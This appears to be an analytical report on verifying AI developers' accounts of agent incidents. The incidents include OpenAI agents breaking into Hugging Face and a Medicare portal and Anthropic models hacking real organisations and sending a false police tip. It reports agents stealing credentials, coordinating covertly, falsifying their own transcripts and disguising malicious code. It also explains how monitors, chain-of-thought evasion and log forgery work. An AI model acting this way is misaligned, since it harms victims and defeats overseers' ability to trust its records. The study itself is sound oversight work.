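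OpenAI's explanation of how the behaviour developed in training is equally hard to check. OpenAI reports that agents increasingly probed their computing environment for weaknesses during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for doing so. This is plausible, and OpenAI gives examples. But its chart covers only "some part" of that run, according to the caption. An outsider would need data from the rest of the run to tell whether the increase was typical, and data from comparable runs of other models to tell whether the same thing happened in them.

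OpenAI makes several claims about what would have prevented the incident, including that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But according to the summary, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitor better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident. A fairer test would use incidents that its designers had not studied.

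The company also reports that its normal product safeguards can reduce a model's tendency to attack outside its assigned task more than a hundredfold. It does not say which model it tested. The report attributes the improvement in one place to the software and instructions used in ChatGPT, and in another to those used in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the company may have tested both. If OpenAI published the setup, an independent laboratory could repeat the experiment and check whether the result also holds for the model that led the attack.

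Even a simple claim about containment can require an inspection to verify. On 28 July OpenAI said publicly that it had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. According to the later report, staff found and shut down another saved version from the same model family on 29 July. The public statement may have been true of the version involved in the attack, but an inspector would have to search for other copies before agreeing that OpenAI had contained the model.

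### CrowdStrike's part

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to examine some of what METR and Redwood could not. OpenAI said in its July update that CrowdStrike was helping it validate its understanding of what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and how they had affected other companies. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to assess the extent of the intrusion, so CrowdStrike's work could have covered something important that their review left out.

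The technical report does not list the "key findings" that CrowdStrike helped to validate, or the evidence CrowdStrike examined. According to the report, OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. As with Capital One and Mandiant, one aim may have been to keep any CrowdStrike report out of court. But companies normally involve lawyers after a serious breach, and doing so does not suggest that CrowdStrike found anything damaging.

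Readers therefore cannot tell whether CrowdStrike checked, for example, the figure of 41 Hugging Face workers or the claim that no internal system had run the tampered software image. OpenAI could clear this up without releasing a confidential report by publishing a short statement, signed by CrowdStrike, that lists the findings the firm tested and any it could not confirm.

### Was the investigation independent?

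The investigators also posted their report on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* were glad it existed but disagreed about its terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody outside had investigated how agents became administrators of OpenAI's own cluster. The commenter also objected that the investigators could not run the main model and had relied on a model involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts.

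Another commenter argued that the report was not independent "in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same researchers next time. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has, or a law requiring such investigations for incidents above a set severity.

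OpenAI was the company under investigation and also controlled access to it, whereas the NTSB could cut off Boeing's access to the door plug investigation.

The report was still independent in some respects. The investigators reached their own view of the agents' motives, contradicted OpenAI on tampering and described the limits of their evidence at length. The redaction statement also made it harder for OpenAI to hide something important without readers noticing.

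The better argument is that the investigators depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which they partly concede. They wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions but did not say which judgement calls were affected, so readers cannot adjust for the effect.

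A third commenter thought the investigators should have asked for earlier records once they learned that agents had begun coordinating before the agreed dates. If OpenAI refused, the commenter argued, the investigators should have withdrawn publicly or at least pointed out the gap. Someone else added that the investigators had some leverage because OpenAI had already announced their involvement.

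The investigators state on the opening page that the earlier incidents in training were out of scope. Withdrawing would have embarrassed OpenAI, but the public would not have learned how many agents there were, seen the evidence about their motives or found out that transcripts had been falsified. The threat to withdraw would have been more useful in negotiating for a wider date range or a question about what staff had known.

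In OpenAI's defence, other commenters noted that it had invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate. Wijk and colleagues themselves called the company very forthcoming and thought the exercise set a strong precedent. OpenAI gave them wider access to data about the agents, more time and higher limits on how fast they could use its models. But it did not add any questions about its staff or move the dates to include the weeks before 26 June, and it offered very little evidence about its own decisions.

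Defenders can also argue that if outsiders demand too much or write too harshly, the next developer may invite nobody. That fear is reasonable, but one investigation cannot show how much other companies would be deterred. If the fear is justified, it is also a reason to read voluntary reports with caution, because investigators who want another invitation have an incentive to soften their criticism.

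A law guaranteeing access would remove much of that pressure, but it might not secure the same help. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, and they reran the investigators' calculations with a larger sample. A company forced to cooperate might hand over the same files and explain little. Developers and investigators could reduce both problems by agreeing on terms before an incident. The agreement could let investigators choose the dates, question the staff who handled early alerts and read the developer's report before publication. A developer would find those terms easier to accept before it knew what an investigation might uncover.

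## Whether the logs can be trusted

Better access would have given METR and Redwood more of OpenAI's records, but the records would still have had gaps, and some of them were false. The investigators tested their own evidence and published the results, including some that weakened their conclusions.

They recovered about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages from the copy of the agents' message board, and could compare these with the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

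### Tracing a hundred messages

To check how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered, Wijk and colleagues randomly selected 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. An AI system then searched the transcripts for the action that produced each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message. It could not trace the last one.

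Most of the six occurred during gaps in the transcripts. One agent's program posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. In other cases, the agent's computing environment had restarted from an earlier state, and the record of its recent actions was lost. The investigators therefore concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it.

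A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. Even if the search had traced all 100 messages, some of the others might still be untraceable. If 3% of all messages were untraceable, a random sample of 100 would contain only traceable ones about 4.8% of the time (0.97^100). Statisticians usually reject values that would give the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound on the untraceable share would be about 3%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing three by the sample size.

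The search failed to trace one message, which raises the upper bound on the missing share of activity to about 4.7%. The sample therefore barely supports "over 95%", and "well over" fits the best estimate, 99%, better than it fits the bound. Counting the seven messages whose exact action the search did not find as missing gives an upper bound of about 13%, so the transcripts could hold as little as 87% of the activity. A separate estimate that restarts had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity makes the investigators' higher figure more plausible.

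These calculations assume that the search made no mistakes. But when OpenAI repeated the investigators' search for 15 messages in more detail, it traced six instead of three, so the first search had missed at least half of the matches. Missed matches make the evidence look less complete than it is, which is the safer error. False matches would have the opposite effect, so a second reader should check the matches as well as the failures.

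The sample also can't show what agents wrote elsewhere. All 100 messages came from one board, but agents also communicated in other parts of the same software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. The investigators thought this was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested that the other channels were minor. But OpenAI had selected most of those transcripts because they mentioned the main board, so agents that used only another channel could easily have been left out.

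Even a small gap in the logs can leave out something important. If one percent of 63,000 messages are missing, that is 630 messages, and a single one could contain the password that made an attack possible. Gaps may also be more common at the moments investigators most want to see, since some agents seem to have crashed their own environments while trying something risky.

The order of events was uncertain too. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from occasions when an agent saw the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The test favoured the method, because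 known times tend to cluster and a hidden one usually had a close neighbour. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day agents began the attack, but maybe not which of two agents acted first.

Messages from an earlier board may still be recoverable. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a new server on 6 July had erased them, but according to OpenAI's technical report, staff had preserved the old server's storage the day before. If that copy is intact, it may contain the messages agents exchanged before the attack, and a later investigator should ask for it.

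### When the subject can alter the record

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

AI agents under investigation may have altered the main record of their own behaviour, which a failed aircraft part cannot do. People can also tamper with evidence, and at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant employees made false statements to the regulator. Investigators of human misconduct expect this and look for records the suspects could not reach. Investigators of an AI incident have to do the same, first establishing which systems the agents controlled and when, then giving more weight to records kept elsewhere.

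The investigators doubted that they had missed large-scale falsification. Every case they found was a small, obvious test. They argued that if some agents had learned to alter records without leaving a trace, others would probably have made partly successful attempts that were easier to spot. The investigators found no such attempts. They also saw no agent change a transcript after the logging system had stored it.

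This argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for the transcripts than for the message board. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the machines that ran the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from those last days. They also expected that the true share of falsified transcripts was somewhat above 7%, because their AI search had missed at least one case they already knew about.

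The agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer, not people. That matters when judging the model, but a false log entry misleads an investigator whatever its purpose. The concern is not limited to this incident, as METR (2026) includes "erasing evidence" in its examples of deceptive behaviour when it rates incidents involving AI agents.

### AI systems as analysts

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators had six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

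These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. Several mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The first search for deception found none of the falsified transcripts.

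Results also depended on how the investigators framed a question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, using looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Neither figure is wrong, but a review that published only one could give a very different impression depending on which one it was.

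The analysts' accounts also tended to favor the agents. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, under a label that made it look like a routine test. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. This kind of mistake is harder to catch than a wrong number because every fact in the summary can be correct.

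Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected one. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and they worried that reading about this could prompt it to cooperate again. Ordinary error seems the more likely explanation for the lapses they found. But the investigators could not tell from a lenient summary alone whether the analyst had been careless or was covering for the agents.

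Research on simpler logs gives further reason for caution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested language models on logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but those logs were far shorter than the OpenAI logs.

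Investigators could measure how reliable their analysts are before relying on them. For example, they could add 50 transcripts containing known misconduct and count how many the analyst found. They could also have people read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the analyst's verdicts, or repeat the work with a model from another company. These checks would not remove every error, but readers would know roughly how many to expect.

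Investigators cannot always use another company's model. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. METR and Redwood ran into similar filters at first, and OpenAI turned them off. Investigators who want to use a model unconnected to the developer under review may therefore need a competitor's cooperation.

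### What a model's reasoning can establish

The investigators relied on the agents' chains of thought to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents seemed to think that the scorer would not read this text, and a search found no sign that they had tried to manipulate it. Deliberate deception therefore probably affected the chains of thought less than it affected the record of the agents' actions. But a model can leave out what influenced it without trying to deceive anyone.

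Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had led the model to it.

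A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but a long attack is harder to carry out that way because the agent has to keep track of what it has tried and what it plans to do next. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) found that models struggled to hide their aims when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning.

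These experiments suggest that an agent's reasoning is better evidence of its plan than of its motive. If an agent writes that it will use a stolen password to open a database and then does so, the text and the action support each other. But no single action can confirm an agent's claim that it joined the attack to help its peers.

### How a hash-chained log works

A developer can make it much harder for anyone to alter a log unnoticed, usually by using a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, called a hash, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. Haber and Stornetta invented the method to date documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agents' runs.

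In a toy example of the chain, an agent emails files and its log records how many it sends each time. Starting from 10, the software computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of files sent and keeping the last two digits. Someone later changes the second entry from 45 files to 5.

| Entry | Files in the original log | Original fingerprint | Files in the altered log | Recalculated fingerprint |
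|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 82 | 12 | 82 |
| 2 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 79 |
| 3 | 8 | 41 | 8 | 61 |

If the forger leaves the old fingerprints in place, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 79 for the second entry instead of the stored 19. A more careful forger would replace the fingerprints as well. The altered log would then be consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But if the operator had already given the original last fingerprint, 41, to an outsider, the outsider could see that it doesn't match the new one, 61.

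The forger could cheat the toy function by also changing the third entry to 88, which would bring the fingerprint back to 41. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a number 256 binary digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different log with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents are allowed to do. The system uses SHA-256 and numbers every entry so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. But according to the paper, only a copy of the fingerprint held outside the system would reveal that someone had rewritten the entire log.

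Depositing a fingerprint proves that the log existed in a particular form at the time of the deposit. When the outsider later sees the log, they can check whether it has changed. They don't need to see it before then, so a developer can make deposits without revealing trade secrets. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if a log is kept entirely within the operator's own systems, others still have to trust the operator.

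The operator would need to deposit fingerprints often, because somebody could rewrite any entry added since the last deposit. If OpenAI had deposited a fingerprint of the message board every hour from 8 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone altered the earlier messages after agents took control of the machines. They would have been unable to check only the messages posted since the last reliable deposit.

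### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects only what enters the log. If the agent in the toy example sends a fourth batch of files and the software never records it, the log still ends in 41 and matches the deposit. If the software records 5 files instead of 45 from the start, the outsider receives 61, and the false log will always match it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log with outside deposits, says that completeness is not one of its goals.

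A hash chain could only have shown that nobody had changed the entries after OpenAI's logging system stored them. It would not have exposed entries that were already false at that point.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a missing log entry. A company says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. But the mail server's separate log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the agent's log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. Zhao concludes that an auditor cannot say whether the fourth email broke the rule until another record shows who sent it.

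Zhao also shows that it takes less evidence to disprove the company's claim than to support it. One email that the agent definitely sent without approval disproves it, if the record of approvals is complete. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that no other emails exist, which the agent's own log can't provide. A developer that says it found no sign of further harm faces the same difficulty, however well it has protected its log.

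Zhao cites one experiment on this problem, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The software that runs an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity, and the researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. By the rule of three, the outside log could still miss up to about one in ten such cases, and the result depends on that log covering the actions in question. But it supports Zhao's main recommendation that something other than the agent should record each type of important action.

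Standards for these logs are still in draft. According to Zhao, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, requires audit records for AI agents to be tamper-evident. Its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email, so a log that follows the draft could show that an agent sent a message but not who received it.

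### Linking an action to an agent

An investigator who knows what happened still has to find out which agent did it. In Zhao's example, this was impossible because the agent and an employee could have shared an account. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads also shared a credential, which they used for the software store that agents turned into a message board. An investigator whose records showed only that credential could not have identified the agent that used it.

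Wijk and colleagues had to link messages to agents by searching the transcripts and following the names that agents gave themselves. These names were useful clues, but one agent could use another's. On 13 July, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. The investigators found 19 names with keys and 429 signed messages, a tiny share of the total. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key wrote the message, but an investigator would still need the transcripts to learn which agent held it.

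Developers can make this much easier by giving every run its own credential and having the receiving server record which credential each request used. The agent should not be able to read other agents' credentials, or it could act under their names. *aiAuthZ* goes further by keeping the keys outside the environment where the agent runs.

Each log entry should also identify the version of the model. OpenAI's tests in July involved several related models, and reviewers who blame the wrong one may recommend retraining a model that behaved properly. A developer could identify the version with a fingerprint of the model's files, without revealing how the model works.

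### How long to keep the evidence

Evidence is useful only if it still exists when someone knows to look for it. OpenAI dates the first message between its agents to 12 May and the discovery of its link to the Hugging Face attack to 20 July, 69 days later. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as Boeing did with its security video, all transcripts from before 20 June would have been gone by then.

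A rule that suspended deletion after a security alert would help, but it could not make up for a short retention period. After the 27 June alert, such a rule would have saved records only as far back as 28 May, but agents had already reached the internet without permission by 26 May. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the Hugging Face incident and for the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines plane, which went unnoticed for about 15 weeks.

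Keeping every transcript for years would create other problems, since many contain customers' personal information. *aiAuthZ* can partly solve this by erasing the contents of old entries but keeping their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its checks. An investigator could then confirm that an agent had requested an action and whether the system had allowed it, but could no longer read the details. The developer would therefore need to suspend erasure as soon as it suspected an incident.

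Stopping an attack can also destroy evidence. In July, OpenAI wiped machines it knew were compromised, reinstalled their software and began to rebuild an entire cluster. It had good security reasons, but wiping a machine removes any traces the agents left on it. Staff should copy the disks first when this wouldn't let the attack continue.

### Keeping the model for later tests

Transcripts show what agents did on one occasion. An investigator needs access to the model to learn how likely they are to do it again. According to The Decoder, METR also suggests that deeper investigations remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The developer would have to keep that data and train another version of the model.

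If OpenAI deposits a fingerprint of the research model's stored files with an outsider, a future investigator can check that nobody has replaced or modified the files since. To prove that these files produced the agents that attacked Hugging Face, the investigator would also need logs from July that identify which version of the model ran each agent.

Besides the model, investigators would need the agents' original instructions, the software the agents could use, the test tasks and the settings that controlled how long each agent could run. A repaired test environment might prevent the behaviour even if the model had not changed, so the developer should keep a copy of the faulty one, isolated from anything the agents could damage.

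Investigators would also need many runs. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If one agent in 1,000 would start a message board, about 20 in a group of 20,000 would do so, but an investigator who ran 100 agents would have about a 90% chance of seeing none. The agents would also have to run at the same time and share the same software store, because an agent tested alone would have no other agents to answer its messages.

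## Checking a developer against records it does not hold

Corroboration means comparing a developer's account of an incident with records the developer does not hold, such as those of victims, governments and test contractors. When an agent has reached somebody else's computers, those computers may have logged what it did. Outsiders may then be able to check part of the account without the developer's help, which they would need to rerun the incident.

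Records held by others are strong evidence about outward events, such as requests sent to a victim's server. The server can log when a request arrived, what the sender asked for and what the server returned. The developer cannot edit that log, and the people who set it up had no reason to slant it. If the developer reports ten requests and the log contains forty, the developer has to explain the other thirty.

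The same log is weak evidence about causes inside the developer's company, because it doesn't contain the agent's instructions, its training or the messages staff sent each other. Victims can often only repeat what the developer told them about the cause, so both may give the same explanation although only the developer has any evidence for it.

### Hugging Face spoke first

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again for help revoking stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

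According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July, a month before OpenAI's report, with times to the minute and the agents' commands quoted verbatim. Staff recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to figures quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to write its report knowing that readers could compare it with a detailed account from the victim.

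OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on when the attack ended but not on when it began. OpenAI dated the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, starting two days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. The two companies probably defined the attack differently, since Hugging Face also counted an earlier stage in which agents moved through other companies' systems to reach a place to launch the attack.

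Some of Hugging Face's evidence came from outside the company. Its staff started from logs that the agent had left on an outside code-running service, then matched them to the company's server logs. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also contributed to the post-mortem. An investigator who wanted two independent accounts would have to go back to the server logs and set aside anything Hugging Face had learned from OpenAI.

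### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

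Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency's security staff and penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, confirmed a vulnerability in the portal. The agency took the portal offline that evening.

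That confirmed the flaw existed, but the agency also needed to know how far the agent had gone. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. On 18 September the agency's staff were still checking their own logs to see whether the agent had done anything else.

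That same day, officials told the minister in a briefing that there was no evidence of access to patient records. The briefing's list of things that had not happened closely resembles the list in OpenAI's email. The officials may have been repeating what OpenAI had told them, so the two documents may not be independent sources.

Services Australia could do its own check only if it still had its logs from June, almost three months before OpenAI's email.

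The documents are also a reason to think that victims may not want to publish what they know. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek a commitment that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". A victim may reasonably want time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. But the public saw these messages only because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

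### What the hearing added

At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The committee could ask about the reasons for OpenAI's decisions, which server logs in Canberra would not show. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that, when asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

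Both reasons are plausible, but they are the company's account, given after the delay had become a scandal. To test them, the committee would need the messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged between 12 August and 10 September. The messages would support Kwon if they were full of unanswered technical questions, but not if the technical work had finished in August and the later messages were about publicity.

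Other statements were easier to check. Kwon said OpenAI had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, and the state could compare the email with its logs. He also said OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted against their users' intentions. A regulator could ask for the list of organisations and contact a sample.

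### Anthropic's tests and their contractor

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own past security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and that by the next day staff had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic sent notices to the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

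The models had been attacking fictional companies in a test environment run by a contractor, Irregular. They had been told they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed an intrusion.

A few outsiders may still hold useful records. In the second case, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. PyPI could confirm when the package was uploaded and removed. In the third case, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Their owners might find the scan in their logs, but scans are so common that few would have reason to investigate one.

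Irregular could also help test Anthropic's explanation that the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies about internet access. Each should have its own copies of the emails and specifications in which they discussed the tests, so an investigator could compare the two sets to see who had told whom what. Corroboration about causes is generally weak, but this case is an exception because the mistake happened between two organisations. Irregular isn't a neutral witness, though, since it may share the blame and depends on developers for work.

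Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. If several developers use the same contractor, the contractor's records could show whether one mistake affected more than one of them.

Anthropic's July account was incomplete. The company had searched 141,006 test runs but missed a separate batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Those transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, in January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. No victim's records led to this correction. It came during preparation for an outside review, though Anthropic might have found the transcripts anyway.

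The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents came from tests built by the same contractor. The larger search is reassuring only if it included every relevant transcript. The first search missed a batch, and no one could have told that from its size.

### The false tip

On 18 July a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the police website, although the site did not describe a suspect. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

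Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the police issued a press release on the morning of 9 October, before Anthropic published its own report that day. The police confirmed the date of the tip. They added that a spam filter had caught it, so no investigator had acted on it, which Anthropic could not have learned from its transcripts.

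But the police had no independent explanation of why the model sent the tip. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content for a test on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the model's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. An outsider would need the instructions and the transcript to check either statement.

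The police had held their own record of the tip since July, but the model had left the form's name and contact fields blank, so the tip gave them no reason to suspect an AI developer. Many victims may likewise have evidence but not know that it belongs to an incident until the developer tells them.

### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's October report also covered the model that submitted a real government form instead of a practice copy. The company didn't name the agency because some of the affected organisations had asked it not to. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications and that nobody had processed them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Hoefer treats these as the forms in Anthropic's example, which fits the facts but relies on combining Anthropic's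 statement with the spokesman's.

The reports disagree about when the AI agent filed the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost's Greek-language article *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026.

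If the 19 submissions date from August 2025, Anthropic failed to notice them for more than a year. If they date from August 2026, its model sent them to a live government website after the company had begun searching its transcripts for this kind of problem. The State Department could settle which year is correct by publishing the dates.

### How long each step took

| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | First public account | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
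|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 9 July 2026 | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 11 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, by the prime minister | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) | 30 July, by Anthropic | About 12–16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days |
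| Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October, by the police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | August 2025 or August 2026 (19); May 2026 (1) | Late September | 8 October | By 10 October, by the State Department and the press | About 4–5 months for the one in May | About 1–3 weeks |

Some Australian sources date the Medicare breach to 18 June. It happened between 4am and 5am on 19 June, Canberra time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. An investigator should therefore convert every record to one time zone before looking for contradictions.

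Most of the delay came before the developers knew about the incidents. The Philadelphia police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72. A rule requiring developers to notify victims within three days of discovery would have shortened that delay only to 75 days. In the Medicare case, the same rule would have cut the delay from 83 days to at most 57. Better monitoring would have saved much more time in both cases.

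The outside records confirm when an incident happened and when the notice arrived, but not when the developer discovered the incident. The police know that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September only because Anthropic told them. If someone at the company had seen it in August, the police would have no way of knowing. An investigator would need internal messages, or a log of who had opened the transcript and when.

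### When testers and strangers hold the evidence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, holds better evidence about its own tests than a victim normally has about an incident. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of these tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was running without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse, and the testers had deliberately given it some internet access.

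The Institute ran the test, so it should know what instructions the model received and what the model could access. It is therefore a good source on part of the cause, though it can't explain how training shaped the model's behaviour. The Institute is also reviewing its own work, because the testers chose to connect the model to the internet. Anthropic is an outside party to that decision.

The Institute can report only on models it has access to. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 from the Institute.

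Outsiders sometimes find evidence of an incident first, when the traces are public, but they may still need the developer to confirm whose agents left them. Infosecurity Magazine also describes a report of 4 September which found that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, an article in Russian, says that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a failed attempt by agents to attack the US Department of Education's website. Those agents were presumably OpenAI's.

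Developers could make such searches much easier by publishing the network addresses their test agents use. Any website owner could then look for those addresses in old logs. Outsiders could also test claims that no breach occurred. At the Sydney hearing, for example, Anthropic's head of safeguards said that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government sites. With a list of addresses, the Australian government could search its own logs for any visits that Anthropic had missed. Such a search would not find agents that had gone through another company's servers, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

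### Incidents that never leave the building

When an incident is confined to a developer's own systems, only the developer has records of it. OpenAI reported that its agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, stored on its own systems. If the true number had been 2,000, or if OpenAI had left the secrets out of its report, no outsider would have had a log showing that the report was wrong or incomplete.

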